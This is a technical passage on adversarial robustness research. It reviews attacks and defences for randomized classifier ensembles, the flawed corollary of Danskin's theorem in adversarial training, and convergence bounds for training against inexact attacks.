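Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members greedily, from most to least probable. For each one, it treats the network as linear near the current input, estimates the nearest decision boundary, and adjusts the change to the input to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble doesn't rise. For two-class linear classifiers that all get the original input right, ARC provably finds a change that makes at least one member misclassify the input whenever such a change exists.

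The table shows accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with $\epsilon=4$ for ImageNet and $\epsilon=8$ for the other datasets. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Single network, PGD | Boosted ensemble, adaptive PGD | Boosted ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

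Under ARC, every ensemble did worse than a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble used its robust network about 90% of the time. If the added network were always wrong, the accuracy would be about $0.9\times45.7\%=41.1\%$, which is close to the measured accuracy under ARC, so the added network contributed almost nothing. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and attacked with ARC, the best policy was always to use the robust network.

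They also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that tries to give each network different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the attacks made for the others but none of those made for it. The random mixture of the three networks was 43.4% accurate under adaptive PGD and 14.9% accurate under ARC.

### How much an ensemble can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out the best a mixture could achieve. With two networks, either an even mixture or one network alone is always optimal. In the earlier tests of boosted adversarial training, the measured optimum was near 90 to 10, which already suggested that the attack was faulty.

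For $M$ networks with adversarial risks $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, every mixture has a risk of at least

$$\min_{k}\ \frac{\eta_k}{k}.$$

The best case is an even mixture of $k$ networks that are all vulnerable on the same inputs, but where no single change to an input fools more than one network. The attacker then succeeds with probability $1/k$ on those inputs.

In the boosted ensemble for CIFAR-10, the robust network had a risk of 54.3% and the added network a risk of essentially 100%. The bound is $\min(54.3\%,\,50\%)=50\%$, so the true accuracy under attack could not exceed 50%. The 61.1% measured with adaptive PGD was therefore too high.

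The bound is much less restrictive for ensembles of robust networks. Five networks with a risk of 58% each could in principle form a mixture with a risk of 11.6%. In practice, mixtures don't get close to that figure, because a change that fools one network usually fools others too.

### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method called BARRE. It starts with one adversarially trained network. Each new network begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. This keeps the new network robust, which boosted adversarial training failed to do. BARRE also recomputes each network's probability during training.

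The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under ARC for three network designs. The networks in each independent ensemble differ only in their random starting weights.

| Design | Members in ensemble | Single network | Independent ensemble | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

BARRE gains between 3 and 5 points over a single network, but at least 70% of each gain comes from simply mixing independently trained networks. Its main advantage is that it needs little computation per query. With four ResNet-20 networks, BARRE reached 46.4%, while a deterministic ensemble that combines the outputs of all four reached 46.3% and needed four times as much computation per query. Both must store all the networks.

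### Algorithms for the optimal mixture

Other researchers tried to compute the equilibrium mixture directly. Meunier and colleagues first considered $m$ fixed classifiers, where only their probabilities remain to be chosen. In each round, their algorithm attacks the current mixture, measures each member's loss on the altered data, and lowers the probabilities of members with high losses. After $T$ rounds, the best mixture so far has a robust loss within

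$$2\delta+\frac{2B\sqrt m}{\sqrt T}$$

of the optimum, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ measures the error of the attack. With four classifiers, $B=1$ and a perfect attack, it takes 10,000 rounds to guarantee a loss within 0.04 of the optimum. Each round also requires the best attack on the mixture, which is usually NP-hard to find.

Their other algorithm avoids that search by sampling random points from each threat set and taking a smooth version of the maximum loss. The smoothed problem is convex and easy to optimise. However, the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{B/\alpha}$, which grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, and a smaller $\alpha$ is needed to bring the smooth maximum closer to the true one. With $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this factor is about 485 million.

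For neural networks, Meunier and colleagues used a heuristic that alternates between training a randomly chosen member on attacks against the mixture and updating the mixture's probabilities. It improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by a little over one percentage point. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long.

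Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, proposed FRAT, an algorithm that updates all the networks in every round. It multiplies each network's probability by $e^{-\eta' L_j}$, where $L_j$ is that network's loss on the altered data and $\eta'$ is a step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The attacker uses PGD with added Gaussian noise, which makes the attack a random draw that favours changes with a high loss.

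They proved that an idealised, continuous-time version of FRAT approaches a mixed Nash equilibrium at a rate of roughly $1/T$. The proof assumes a smooth, bounded loss and an initial distribution that covers the entire space of network weights. It also sets the networks' learning rate proportional to $1/T^2$, so over a time $T$ their weights move only by an amount proportional to $1/T$. The convergence therefore comes from shifting probability among networks that were present at the start. The initial mixture in the experiments contained only two to four networks and covered almost none of the space, so the theorem provides little information about the result.

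Xie and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two losses. Under attack, a single network had an accuracy of 47.6%, the heuristic from Meunier and colleagues 47.3% with four networks, and FRAT 49.4% with four networks. FRAT took 3.19 seconds per training step, against 0.72 for the single network. The boosted ensemble scored 53.3% when the attack used cross-entropy, the loss from its training, but only 45.0% against both losses combined, so its apparent advantage disappeared even without ARC. FRAT's measured accuracy may also be too high, since AutoPGD does not attack members one at a time.

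### A stronger attack in 2025

ARC can miss a small region where a single change fools several members at once, because it concentrates on one member at a time. The lattice climber attack from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues keeps a pool of members that a single change can fool together. It tries adding each remaining member in turn, and leaves that member out if it can't find a change that fools the whole enlarged pool. Its loss ignores members that are already wrong, so the attack doesn't try to make them more wrong.

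For two-class linear classifiers and suitable settings, the attack's final pool is maximal, meaning that no single change fools every member of the pool and another classifier as well. A different pool might have a higher total probability, and finding the one with the highest is NP-hard. The attack has no guarantee for neural networks.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks with $\epsilon=0.03$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, about the usual size. ADP is another method that trains for diversity.

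| Training method | PGD on the average loss | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| BARRE | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| DVERGE | 35.3% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| ADP | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

No single attack works best against every ensemble. PGD on the average loss works best against ADP, whose members share weaknesses. A fair test should therefore run several attacks and report the result of the strongest.

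Gnecco Heredia and colleagues concluded that a mixture is often no more robust than a single network. This is less clear for BARRE than they suggest. They compared its five-network mixture with a single ResNet-20 that had 45.7% accuracy under PGD in the 2022 paper. In the 2023 paper, the single network had 42.0% accuracy and the mixture 47.4% under the same attack. The lattice climber attack may have removed most of the mixture's advantage, but showing this would require testing a single network with matching training under an equally strong attack.

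Training against the stronger attacks has not helped either. Both research groups got more robust mixtures by training against PGD on the average loss than by training against ARC, even though ARC exposes weaknesses that PGD misses.

### Repeated queries and recent defences

Randomising helps less if the attacker can repeat a query and needs only one success, for example to get a banned image past a filter. If an altered image fools one of five equally likely networks, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

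Some defences randomise the confidence scores that users see, to mislead attackers who search by comparing scores. Attackers can remove much of this noise by averaging repeated answers. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack that did this succeeded on almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images against one earlier random-noise defence and on about 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which multiplies the scores by a random factor. A wider range of factors forces the attacker to average more answers but doesn't make the attack impossible.

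*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) avoids randomness for this reason, switching between two distorted outputs by a fixed rule. If it chose between them at random with equal probability, an attacker could repeat a query until both had appeared, which takes three queries on average (the paper gives five). *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) also distorts the scores deterministically, because averaging reduces random variation but not a constant bias.

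Researchers still propose random defences against attackers who know the network, and now test them with EOT. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) is one example. Its network correctly classified 86.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 81.8% under Square Attack, which uses only queries. Under PGD, accuracy kept falling between 10 and 100 steps, so a longer attack might lower it further.

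## Does training on the worst-case example lower the worst-case loss?

Each update in adversarial training treats the attacker's change to the input as fixed, whether or not the network is randomised, although the attacker can switch to a different one as soon as the weights move. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, describes how the worst-case loss responds to a small move in the weights. For several years, researchers relied on a supposed corollary that turned out to be false.

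### Danskin's theorem

For one labelled input $(x,y)$, the robust loss is $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. Let $\mathcal S^*(\theta)$ be the set of worst-case changes, and let $g_\delta=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the gradient in the weights when the change is $\delta$. The theorem assumes that

- the threat set $\mathcal S$ is compact,
- the loss is differentiable in the weights for every allowed change, and
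- this gradient varies continuously with the weights and the change.

The robust loss then has a slope in every direction $h$, given by

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)}h^\top g_\delta .$$

After a very small training step, the input change that causes the highest loss must be one that already caused the highest loss, or nearly the highest. If several changes were tied, the attacker picks the one whose loss grows fastest.

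If there is only one worst-case change $\delta^*$, the robust loss is differentiable and its gradient is $g_{\delta^*}$, so training can ignore how the attack depends on the weights. This holds for the logistic regression model with weights $(2,-1)$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, where the attack has a single best corner. The squared length of the gradient at these weights is 0.080, so by the theorem, a step with learning rate 1 should lower the robust loss by about 0.080. The loss actually fell by 0.077, from 0.744 to 0.667.

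### The corollary and its gap

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that, for any worst-case change $\bar\delta$, even if it isn't the only one, $-g_{\bar\delta}$ is a descent direction for the robust loss as long as it isn't zero. In their proof, they set $h=g_{\bar\delta}$ in Danskin's formula, which gives a positive slope of at least $\|g_{\bar\delta}\|^2$.

That calculation shows that the robust loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. A differentiable loss would then fall in the opposite direction, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink where it rises in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary, showing that a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can raise the robust loss however small the learning rate.

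*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) gives a simple case in which a training step on the worst-case example raises the worst-case loss. The loss is $\theta\delta$ and the attacker picks $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient in $\theta$ is 1, and a descent step of size $t$ moves $\theta$ to $-t$, which raises the worst-case loss from 0 to $t$.

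Putting $h=-g_{\bar\delta}$ into the formula gives the correct condition:

$$\phi'(\theta;-g_{\bar\delta})=-\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)}g_{\bar\delta}^\top g_\delta .$$

A gradient step on one worst-case attack lowers the robust loss to first order only if that attack's gradient has a positive inner product with the gradient of every attack tied for the highest loss. If there is only one worst-case attack, this holds whenever its gradient is nonzero.

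The corollary would be true if the attacker were minimising the loss, as in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), where the attacker alters both an input and a model's weights to make the same loss small. The argument is valid there because lowering the loss at one minimiser lowers the minimum, whereas a step lowers a maximum only if it lowers the loss at every maximiser.

### Two tied attacks

The failure in the $|\theta|$ example is mild, because $\theta=0$ is already the best choice. The update can also fail when some step would lower the worst-case loss. Suppose that attacks A and B cause the same loss, and that the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights are $a=(1,2)$ under A and $b=(1,-1)$ under B. Changing the weights by $-tv$, with $t>0$, changes the loss to first order by $-t\,a^\top v$ under A and $-t\,b^\top v$ under B.

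| Step against | Change under A | Change under B | Change in robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=(1,2)$ | $-5t$ | $+t$ | $+t$ |
| $b=(1,-1)$ | $+t$ | $-2t$ | $+t$ |
| The average, $(1,\,0.5)$ | $-2t$ | $-0.5t$ | $-0.5t$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $-t$ | $-t$ | $-t$ |

Training on either attack increases the loss under the other, and the robust loss rises by $t$. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but doesn't make the loss fall. Averaging the two gradients lowers the robust loss here, but not in every case. If $a$ were $(1,4)$, the average would be $(1,\,1.5)$, and a step against it would raise the loss under B by $0.5t$.

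Vectors on the line segment between $a$ and $b$ have the form $\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b=(1,\,3\lambda-1)$, so the shortest is $(1,0)$, at $\lambda=\tfrac13$.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned this observation into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which later applied DDi to text, describes the steps:

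1. Run PGD $M$ times from different starting points, which gives $M$ altered versions of the batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on each version, $g_1,\dots,g_M$.
3. Find non-negative weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$ that sum to 1 and make $v=\sum_m\alpha_m g_m$ as short as possible.
4. Rescale $v$ to length 1 and step against it.

The shortest vector works because every $g_m$ satisfies $g_m^\top v\ge\|v\|^2$. If some $g_m$ did not, moving $v$ slightly towards it would shorten $v$. Stepping against $v$ therefore lowers the loss under all $M$ attacks. If the $g_m$ include enough of the tied gradients, this is also the direction of steepest descent. When $v=0$, no direction lowers the loss under all $M$ attacks to first order.

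The guarantee covers only the attacks that PGD found. In the example above, the step against $(1,0)$ would raise the loss on a third tied attack with gradient $(-1,3)$ by $t$. A batch makes it harder to find all the ties. If each of 128 inputs has two tied attacks, there are $2^{128}$ tied ways to alter the batch, and DDi samples only $M$ of them. Latorre and colleagues prove conditions under which a finite sample still yields the steepest direction.

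DDi also requires more computation than ordinary training. With a $K$-step attack, ordinary training needs $K+1$ gradient computations per update, $K$ for the attack and one for the weights, while DDi needs $M(K+1)$. With a 7-step attack and $M=10$, that is 80 instead of 8. DDi must also store $M$ gradients, each with one entry per weight, and solve a small quadratic problem for the $\alpha_m$.

### Experiments with images and text

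On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over the batch. They found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi, and that training was more stable. Ordinary PGD training still did better when the networks used batch normalisation and ReLU, the activation function $\max(0,z)$. They reported this as a limitation that "current theory is unable to explain".

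The theorem covers neither ReLU, which has a kink at zero, nor batch normalisation, which makes the loss on one image depend on the changes to all the others in the batch, so the attacker can no longer treat each image separately. Cevher's later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, also lists momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each step, among the elements that the theory doesn't cover. The thesis *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Latorre Gomez, 2023) calls DDi the "first theoretically correct descent method for Adversarial Training", but the networks that people usually train don't meet the conditions for that correctness.

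Activation functions also affect adversarial training in ways unrelated to descent directions. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that activations with low curvature narrow the gap between training and test robustness, whether or not they are smooth. A difference in results between smooth and ReLU networks is therefore weak evidence about Danskin's theorem.

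The text experiments were less favourable to DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration* trained a language model to classify film reviews and attacked it by replacing words with synonyms. DDi seemed to make the model far more robust, but the model had become so overconfident that its probabilities barely changed when words were replaced, so the attack had little information to guide its substitutions. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, fitted on unaltered reviews, restores sensible probabilities without changing any classification. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after the attacker made this correction. All three methods rescaled their gradients to a fixed length.

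| Training | Ordinary attack | Attack after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| PGD | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| DDi | 61.1% | 23.1% |

The overconfidence came from the rescaling in step 4 of DDi, not from the choice of direction. The DDi model's average confidence on attacked reviews was 99.9% with rescaling and 86.2% without it. These DDi models used three attacks of three steps each. Lengthening the attacks to five steps raised the corrected accuracy from 23.1% to 31.1%, but using five attacks of that length instead of three gave 28.1%. The results varied by several points between runs, but they suggest that finding a stronger attack helped more than combining extra ones. They don't show whether overconfidence also affected the CIFAR-10 results.

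### Exact ties and near-ties

The failed corollary is still true at most weight settings. Under Danskin's assumptions, the robust loss is locally Lipschitz (its slope is bounded near every point), so it is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Wherever it is differentiable, all tied attacks must have the same gradient, because different gradients would produce a kink under Danskin's formula. The corollary would therefore almost never fail at randomly drawn weights.

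But training doesn't draw weights at random, and minimising a maximum can lead to weights where several attacks tie. In logistic regression with one input $x=0.1$, label $+1$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, the attacker can reverse the sign of the input, so the robust loss is lowest at $w=0$, where the model ignores its input and every attack gives the same loss. The gradient there ranges from $-0.2$ to $0.1$, depending on which attack PGD returns, and almost all of these gradients move the weight away from 0.

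Near-ties also matter because real steps have a finite length. Suppose the losses under A and B are $\theta_1+2\theta_2$ and $\theta_1-\theta_2$, which have the gradients $a$ and $b$ from before. At $\theta=(0,\,0.01)$ the losses are 0.02 and $-0.01$, so A is the only worst attack and $-a$ is a descent direction for the robust loss. But moving along $-a$ lowers the robust loss only for step sizes below 0.03. A step size of 0.1 raises it to 0.09.

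Training can make progress despite such rises. Suppose the ordinary method starts from the tie at $\theta=(0,0)$ and always steps by 0.1 against the gradient of the current worst attack. The robust loss goes from 0 to 0.1, then to $-0.1$ and $-0.3$. Three steps of DDi also reach $-0.3$. The ordinary method steps against $a$ once and against $b$ twice, the same proportions in which DDi mixes the two gradients, but it uses only one attack per step.

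*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights for every allowed change to the input. When several changes tie for the worst case, the gradient at each one is then a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the robust loss from below. A short enough step against a subgradient always brings non-optimal weights closer to the optimum, even if the step raises the loss. This result covers adversarial training of logistic regression but not of neural networks, because their loss isn't convex.

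For neural networks the evidence is indirect. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. The altered images were about as far apart as random points in the threat set, and the loss dipped between them, so they were separate maxima of nearly equal height. Cevher likewise reports that the perturbations found by an attack are "typically not unique". Near-ties therefore seem to be common. But the update fails only if the *weight* gradients of the competing attacks conflict, and distances between altered images don't measure that, since two very different changes to an image may produce similar weight gradients.

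Training on many images at once also reduces the problem, since falls in the robust loss on some images can offset a rise on another. This is consistent with the steady fall in training loss that Mądry and colleagues saw. Cevher told students that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter", but it may matter more when the attacker has more freedom. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that large threat sets scatter the gradients and slow convergence, and that a learning rate that periodically rises and falls improves robustness.

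### Kinks and inexact attacks

Mądry and colleagues knew that two of the theorem's assumptions fail for their networks. The first fails because ReLU makes the loss non-differentiable at some points. They argued that training will never encounter these points because they have measure zero, but the attacker searches for a maximum, which can lie exactly at one of them.

A network with two ReLUs can compute the loss $2-|\delta-\theta|$, where the weight $\theta$ and the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker's best choice is $\delta=\theta$, so the robust loss is 2 for every $\theta$ and its true gradient is 0. But if the attack stops slightly short, at $\delta=\theta-0.01$, the computed gradient is $-1$. With the smooth loss $2-(\delta-\theta)^2$, the same error would give a gradient of only $-0.02$. A tiny error in the attack can therefore make the gradient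 completely wrong when the loss has a kink, but smoothness limits the effect.

The other failed assumption is that the attack finds a global maximum. PGD can stop at a local one. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem then applies to a smaller threat set in which this local maximum is the global one. That argument has the same problem with ties, and it covers only perturbations in the smaller set, which may be different after every update.

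A bigger error can make the update fail even without a tie. If attack A causes a loss of 1.0 and attack B a loss of 0.9, but PGD finds only B, the defender steps against $b$. For every step size $t$, the loss under A and the robust loss then both rise by $t$. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also warns that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the update misleading, but notes that people usually stop the attack early anyway. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to PGD training and justifies the method by its results, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. Proofs that such training converges need an explicit limit on how far the attack may fall short of the maximum.

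## When does training with an imperfect attack converge?

Adversarial training can converge in several senses, and some of them tell a defender little about robustness.

- At a global optimum, the weights have the lowest robust loss that the network can reach. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that finding one is NP-hard in general, even if the attacker's problem is easy.
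- At a stationary point of the robust loss, the gradient is zero, so no small change to the weights lowers the loss at a noticeable rate.
- At a local min-max point, neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move.

A local min-max point may be of little use. In a game with loss $(x-y)^2$, the defender chooses $x$ and the attacker chooses $y$, both between 0 and 1. Both gradients are zero at $x=y=0.2$, so this pair counts as a local min-max point. But the loss there is 0, the worst possible result for the attacker, who could raise it to 0.64 by moving to $y=1$. The defender's best commitment, $x=\tfrac12$, limits the loss to $\tfrac14$.

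Stationary points need a careful definition, because the robust loss $\rho$ can have a kink where several attacks tie. The robust loss $|\theta|$ has slope $1$ or $-1$ everywhere except at its minimum, so even $\theta=0.01$ doesn't count as nearly stationary. Lin and colleagues therefore use the gradient of a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope:

$$\rho_\lambda(\theta)=\min_{w}\Big[\rho(w)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|w-\theta\|^2\Big].$$

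With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the envelope of $|\theta|$ has a gradient of only 0.02 at $\theta=0.01$. In general, when the envelope's gradient is small, $\theta$ is close to weights from which no direction lowers $\rho$ quickly.

Jin and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient descent converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and the attack is nearly perfect. The error is proportional to how far the attack's loss falls short of the maximum, and the proof does not assume that the attacker's problem is concave. Individual steps may still raise the robust loss where several perturbations tie for the highest loss. The main obstacle is therefore finding a nearly perfect attack, which most convergence theorems avoid by assuming concavity.

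### Measuring how close an attack is to a maximum

PGD usually stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has reached a maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of how much remains to be gained, which they call the first-order stationary condition. For an altered input $x'$ in the max-norm threat set around $x$, it is

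$$c(x')=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}(z-x')^\top g=\epsilon\|g\|_1-(x'-x)^\top g,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y).$$

This is the largest further rise in the loss that the attacker could get if the gradient stayed the same.

If $\epsilon=0.1$, the gradient is $(3,-1)$ and the current change is $(0.1,\,0.05)$, then the first term is $0.1\times(3+1)=0.4$ and the second is $0.1\times3-0.05\times1=0.25$, so $c=0.15$. The first input value has already moved as far as it can in the right direction. The second should have changed by $-0.1$ instead of $0.05$, and correcting it would gain 0.15.

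The gradient changes as the input moves, so $c$ is only an estimate of the remaining gain. If the loss is concave in the input, the true remaining gain is at most $c$. For logistic regression, the loss is convex in the input, so the gain is at least $c$. In the attack on the model with weights $(2,-1)$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, $c$ is 0.135 after one step, but moving on to the best corner raises the loss by 0.146. Even $c=0$ doesn't prove the attack has found a maximum. In the $(x-y)^2$ example, $c$ is zero at $x=y=0.2$, where the attacker is at a minimum.

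On CIFAR-10, however, the measure tracked attack strength well. Wang and colleagues sorted altered test images into 20 groups by $c$, and accuracy fell roughly linearly as $c$ approached zero. They also trained networks against PGD with different step sizes. The more robust networks had trained on attacks with $c$ closer to zero, although the distribution of losses was almost the same for all the networks.

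### The error that an inexact attack leaves

Wang and colleagues then proved a convergence theorem for training in which every attack satisfies $c\le\tau$. It assumes that

- the gradients of the loss change at a bounded rate as the weights and inputs change,
- the loss is $\mu$-strongly concave in the input throughout the threat set, so it curves downward by at least $\mu$ in every direction, and
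- the gradients from random batches of training data have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.

With a suitable step size, and for large enough $T$, the weights $\theta^0,\dots,\theta^{T-1}$ visited in $T$ steps satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\rho(\theta^t)\|^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2B^2\tau}{\mu}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the initial robust loss and its minimum, $K$ bounds how fast the gradient of $\rho$ changes, and $B$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends on the attack.

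The floor follows from strong concavity, which puts any attack with $c\le\tau$ within $\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$ of the best one. The weight gradient computed from it is therefore off by at most $B\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$. With $B=1$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.01$, the floor is 0.04, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.2. Halving that length requires a $\tau$ four times smaller.

ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy can't meet the theorem's concavity assumption. The input space divides into regions on which such a network is affine, so cross-entropy is convex in the input on each region. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the networks people most often train.

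### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

Wang and colleagues noticed that PGD finds attacks with a low $c$ more easily early in training than later, and suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks at the start. Replacing PGD with a single-step attack for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data made the final network more robust and raised the share of late-stage attacks with $c$ below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%.

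Their "dynamic" training method makes this change gradual. The limit on $c$ starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero over the first 100 passes, and PGD stops altering an image once its $c$ is within the limit. PGD takes at most 10 steps, so it may stop before $c$ reaches the limit, and the theorem's condition $c\le\tau$ may not hold.

The table compares dynamic training with standard PGD training and with a "curriculum" that increases the number of attack steps over time. It gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with $\epsilon=8$. The last column gives accuracy under a 30-step attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss instead of cross-entropy.

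| Network | Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Standard | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| 8 layers | Curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| 8 layers | Dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| WideResNet | Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

Dynamic training gains 0.9 percentage points on the small network and 1.5 on the large one, measured under whichever attack does more damage to each network. The theorem doesn't explain this benefit, because a weaker attack can only raise the error bound. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples early in training may interfere with learning useful features.

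### A distance penalty in place of a fixed limit

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the attacker's problem concave by changing it. Their attacker has no fixed limit but incurs a penalty that grows with distance. With a squared Euclidean penalty, the loss on one input becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\max_{x'}\Big[L(\theta,x',y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big].$$

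Suppose the loss curves upward by at most $\ell$ in any direction. The penalty curves downward by $\gamma$ in every direction, so if $\gamma>\ell$, the expression in brackets is $(\gamma-\ell)$-strongly concave. There is then exactly one best attack, and gradient ascent finds it quickly.

For the logistic regression model with weights $(2,-1)$, the upward curvature is at most $\|w\|^2/4=1.25$, so any $\gamma$ above 1.25 is enough. The input $(0.5,\,0.2)$ has a score of 0.8. With $\gamma=2$, the attack moves this input by 0.83 and lowers the score to $-1.05$. With $\gamma=5$, the attack moves it by only 0.18, and the score stays positive at 0.40. A heavier penalty makes the attacker's problem easier to solve but weakens the attack.

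Sinha and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent on the penalised loss approaches a stationary point, even for a nonconvex network. Their bound has the same form as Wang and colleagues' later bound, with a floor of $2B^2\tau/(\gamma-\ell)$, where $\tau$ is here the attack's shortfall in the penalised loss. Wang and colleagues cite this work to support their concavity assumption, but the support is weak because their attacker incurs no penalty.

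The penalised loss also gives a certificate of robustness. An attacker limited to a distance $r$ would incur a penalty of at most $\gamma r^2/2$, so the worst loss within that distance is at most

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)+\frac{\gamma r^2}{2}.$$

In the example with $\gamma=5$, $\phi_\gamma$ is 0.433. For $r=0.18$, the distance the attack moved, the bound is 0.514, which equals the worst loss. For $r=0.3$, the bound is 0.658 and the worst loss is 0.631. Sinha and colleagues extended the certificate to unseen data by adding a statistical error term, but they warn that this term may be too large for security-critical uses.

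These guarantees require smooth activation functions, because no finite penalty can cancel the upward kink of a ReLU. Sinha and colleagues also proved that finding the worst change to an input of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Their network for handwritten digits used smooth activations, and the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The network was more robust than PGD-trained networks to small attacks but less robust to large ones. Defending against large attacks requires a light penalty, which removes the concavity and makes the method a heuristic.

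### How many steps training takes

Lin and colleagues asked whether the attack has to come close to a maximum before each weight update. They studied gradient descent ascent, which alternates one gradient step on the weights with one on the attack. The weights must move much more slowly than the attack so that the attack can adjust to the changing weights.

The table shows how the number of gradient computations grows as $a$, the gradient length at which training may stop, gets smaller. The condition number $\kappa$ is the bound on how fast the gradients change, divided by the strong concavity $\mu$.

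| Attacker's problem | Exact gradients | Gradients from random batches |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | $\kappa^2a^{-2}$ | $\kappa^3a^{-4}$ |
| Concave | $a^{-6}$ | $a^{-8}$ |

Halving $a$ therefore multiplies the work by 4 in the best case and by 256 in the worst. With exact gradients, the attack's step size must be about $\kappa^2$ times the weights' step size in the strongly concave case and about $a^{-4}$ times in the concave case.

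In the strongly concave case, the best attack moves at most $\kappa$ times as far as the weights do, so an attack that takes larger steps than the weights do can follow it. Without strong concavity, the best attack can jump after a tiny change in the weights. The proof instead relies on the robust loss changing slowly, so an attack that was nearly optimal a few steps ago still does fairly well.

The theorems guarantee only that training reaches a nearly stationary point at some step, and the algorithm returns the weights from a randomly chosen step. The final weights may not be nearly stationary, and the attack may still be changing a lot.

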